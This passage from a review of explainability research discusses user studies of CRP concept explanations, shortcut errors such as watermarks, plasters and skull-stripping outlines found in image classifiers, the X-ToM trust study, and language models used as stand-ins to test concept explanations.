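The CRP group also received more information than the other groups, who saw one heatmap per picture. People in the CRP group saw the four most relevant concepts in one layer, each with its own heatmap, masked example images and a suggested name. The program MILAN wrote the names, and the researchers edited some of them.

CRP's heatmaps come from LRP, which on its own led to only 56.6% correct answers, so the material CRP adds probably explains its better result. The study can't show which part of that material helped. For example, a suggested name that mentioned a dark frame would nearly have revealed the answer. Testing another group with the same concepts but no names would have helped to show whether the names mattered.

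Some participants may have read the LRP and Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly and still answered wrongly, because these occasionally showed a lot of relevance on the border even for the network that hardly used it.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem outside the study if artifacts were less common than the border, which affected half of the study's predictions. Suppose an artifact affects only 50 predictions out of 1,000. At the CRP group's accuracy, a person would catch about 45 of them but also flag about 260 unaffected predictions, so only about one in seven flagged predictions would be affected.

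The participants also knew which artifact to look for, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this limit, along with the participants' varying levels of expertise. A person checking a real classifier usually has no such hint and must consider far more than four concepts. In a late layer of VGG-16, an average of 58 of the 512 channels were needed to account for 85% of the relevance in favour of a prediction. But fewer channels may be enough to find a serious problem, because switching off the top 14 lowered the network's confidence by 85%.

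### A watermark in a picture of a safe

Achtibat and colleagues also used CRP to look for errors that nobody had planted. In one case, they started with the photograph of a safe in which filter 361 responded to a watermark. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the horizontal band across the middle where the watermark was. They ranked the filters by their relevance within that band and set the top 20 to zero, one after another. The network became less confident but could still recognise the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not decisive.

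They then looked for other classes in which filter 361 was highly relevant and found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The thin white lettering is hard to see, which may be why people who checked the dataset missed it. Accuracy wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem either, because a network that uses watermarks can do well as long as the test pictures have them too.

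Deleting the filter to fix the error would also remove legitimate evidence, such as a puma's whiskers. Achtibat and colleagues instead suggest correcting the network only for the affected classes. It is reasonable to expect that deleting the filter would make the network worse at recognising pumas, but they did not measure this.

The same kind of test gave a more worrying result for "swimming trunks", a class for which CRP had identified skin and water as relevant. When the researchers switched off the channels for bare skin, the network's confidence in the class fell quickly.

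Using CRP, researchers found that a classifier for skin lesions used a channel that responded to colourful sticking plasters, which appear in many of the dataset's pictures. They took the activations from where a plaster appeared in one picture and copied them into the network as it processed 160 pictures without plasters. On average, the score for an ordinary mole rose the most and the score for melanoma fell the most. Replacing the activations for real plasters with those for plain skin in 25 pictures lowered the score for a mole. Some individual diagnoses changed, so a plaster could plausibly make this network miss a cancer. However, the copied activations came from every channel in the layer, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from the plaster channel.

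The people who found these errors had developed CRP and knew the networks well. It is much less certain that a doctor or an outside auditor would find them with the same tools.

### Brain scans and known anatomy

In medicine, researchers can compare an explanation with what is known about a disease. Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues (2024), who include several of CRP's developers, did this for Alzheimer's disease in *Explainable concept mappings of MRI*. They used maps of R2\*, an MRI measurement that rises with the amount of iron in the brain's grey matter. Patients with Alzheimer's often have extra iron in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

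The data consisted of 226 scans from 117 patients and 226 from 219 people without the disease, matched for age and sex. Over repeated training runs, the network correctly classified an average of 69.7% of the patients' scans and 81.6% of the other scans. The researchers then applied CRP to all eight channels of the last convolutional layer in the best network.

The most relevant concepts were mainly in and next to the basal ganglia. A conventional comparison found that the tissue there differed between patients and the others. In the left putamen, which is part of the basal ganglia, the median R2\* was 30.1 per second in patients and 27.5 in the others. CRP also separated patterns that a single heatmap would have combined. The most important channel had less relevance in the left basal ganglia for patients than for the others, while the second most important had more relevance on both sides.

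This agreement makes it less likely that the network relied on something unrelated to the disease, but part of it follows from how Tinauer and colleagues trained and selected their models. They rewarded the network during training for placing relevance inside the brain and kept only models with at least 95% of it there, so the lack of relevance outside the brain was expected. The concentration around the basal ganglia is more informative because the reward applied equally to the whole brain.

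A heatmap that highlights the right location still doesn't establish what the network detected there. The network could have used the amount of iron, or the size and shape of structures that stand out on the scans. The researchers also used LRP's positive-only rule in every layer, which tends to produce the same heatmap whichever class it explains. The heatmaps for patients and the other participants did look very similar, so the researchers studied the differences between them. Those differences may reflect how the scans differ rather than what counted as evidence for each diagnosis. The study also didn't test whether the heatmaps would help a doctor recognise the roughly one in four scans that the network got wrong.

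A follow-up with the same scans shows how much the explanation can depend on training. In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), one network received skull-stripped scans, in which software had removed everything outside the brain. Another received complete scans but was trained with the reward for placing relevance inside the brain. Their accuracies were nearly equal, at 77.0% and 75.9%. The rewarded network's heatmaps highlighted the basal ganglia, while the other network's heatmaps seemed to depend more on the brain's outline and volume. If the researchers had trained only one of these networks, they might have drawn a different conclusion about how such classifiers recognise the disease.

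An explanation that reveals a shortcut can still look anatomically sensible. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on structural scans from a widely used public collection. With skull-stripping, accuracy was 81.6%, and most of the relevance lay along the edge of the brain. Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, so a doctor might find this convincing. But accuracy stayed between 78.1% and 81.6% when the stripped scans were reduced to pure black and white, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter. On full scans without skull-stripping, accuracy was 71.1%.

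The networks therefore needed little of the detail inside the brain and benefited from a sharp outline that the software had created. That outline still carries real information about shrinkage, so using it isn't necessarily wrong. Retraining on altered scans showed how little the rest of the scan mattered, which a comparison with known anatomy could not have shown.

### An And-Or graph that people can question

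*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which Song-Chun Zhu also worked on, studied how well people understand a system built on an And-Or graph of the human body and its parts. The system can detect an arm directly from the image, from smaller parts it has already found, or from the surrounding body.

A user first sees a blurred photograph and has to work out, for example, whether a person is walking or running. The user can ask where the left arm is, and the system unblurs a circle around evidence for the arm. The system estimates what the user has understood and uses this to choose the size, sharpness and position of the next circle. The user then looks at new, unblurred photographs and predicts which parts the system will detect and which it will miss.

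Akula and colleagues separately scored how well users predicted a system's successes and its failures. Suppose the system finds eight body parts and misses two. If a user expected it to find six of those eight, the user's justified positive trust is 75%. If the user expected it to miss one of the two, justified negative trust is 50%. Someone who assumed the system always works would score 100% for positive trust and 0% for negative trust, so the separate scores reveal blind trust.

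The X-ToM study randomly divided 120 people with no background in computer vision into three groups. One used X-ToM, another saw the system's answers with heatmaps, and the third saw only the answers. The X-ToM group did significantly better on both kinds of trust and on a combined measure called reliance. Heatmaps were no better than no explanation. People who used X-ToM also found its explanations more useful, sufficient and detailed, but they didn't report more confidence or better understanding, and they took about as long to answer as the other groups.

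The result can't be credited to the graph alone, because X-ToM's users also had a conversation adapted to them, while the heatmap group did not. The final questions also asked about the three ways of detecting a part, which X-ToM's circles illustrated and heatmaps did not. The adaptation helped in a separate test, where a version of X-ToM that didn't estimate the user's understanding needed an average of 28 circles instead of 10.5 and had a slightly lower success rate.

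The study also does not show whether And-Or graphs can explain an ordinary neural network. X-ToM itself uses its graph to interpret a picture, so the graph certainly describes the system, whereas Quanshi Zhang's part graphs and interaction graphs have to be extracted from a trained network or its outputs. *CX-ToM* (2021), the successor to X-ToM, again measures trust by comparing the machine's interpretation of an image with the interpretation the user expects.

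People assessed the consistency of Zhang's explanatory graphs but did not predict a network's answers. Ren and colleagues tested interaction graphs mainly against models' outputs and known formulas. It remains unclear whether a person who reads such a graph can predict how the network will judge a new sentence.

### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as stand-ins. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested concept explanations of text classifiers this way. The language model receives a description of the task and, depending on the test, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It may also receive example texts with the classifier's answers and the concepts behind them. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts. It gets no explanations at this stage, because they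 could give the answers away. The score is the share of answers it predicts correctly.

With GPT-4o-mini as the stand-in, testing more than 24,000 combinations of classifier, data and explanation cost about $7. The best method overall was non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activations as sums of patterns with no negative values. Singular value decomposition, an older way of finding such patterns, did better on several technical measures, but its concepts were less useful for predicting the classifier's outputs. The ranking doesn't show how much the best explanations helped.

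Concept explanations don't seem to help much. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer stand-ins and added two other kinds of explanation, word attributions and written reasons. Explanations brought small gains with three of the four language models, but the pattern was reversed with Llama-3.1-8B.

The likely reason is that the stand-ins mostly solved the task themselves. The classifier had misclassified half of the texts in each test, so a stand-in that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, stand-ins scored above 70% when given only the task description and class names. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier, presumably because both models make the same mistakes on some texts.

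Even poor concepts then do little harm. In a test on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described its main concept for "dentist" with words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", which counted against the class. Another used "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The stand-in's average score was 71.2% with either method's concepts. Explanations helped most clearly when the task was hard, such as distinguishing easily confused emotions like anger and annoyance.

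To try to prevent this, ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class\_1", so that the stand-in would have to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues got around this safeguard with a deliberately useless method whose only concepts are the classes themselves, and it beat all the other methods. It explains a prediction of "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon", which reveals what the hidden label means but not how the classifier works.

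*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model with the same architecture as the original to predict the original's answers. The second model also receives explanations for the new texts, which ConSim rules out. If its predictions improve, the explanations could therefore be revealing the answers rather than how the original model reaches them. A model with the same architecture may also use clues that a person would miss.

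Poché and colleagues recommend testing with even more of the classifier's errors, and always including a method that only leaks the labels. Using more errors also makes sense in studies with people, because anyone who can tell a good film review from a bad one will predict most of an accurate classifier's answers without an explanation. Only the mistakes show whether the explanation helped. The border study avoided this problem, because recognising what is in a photograph doesn't reveal whether the border affected the prediction.
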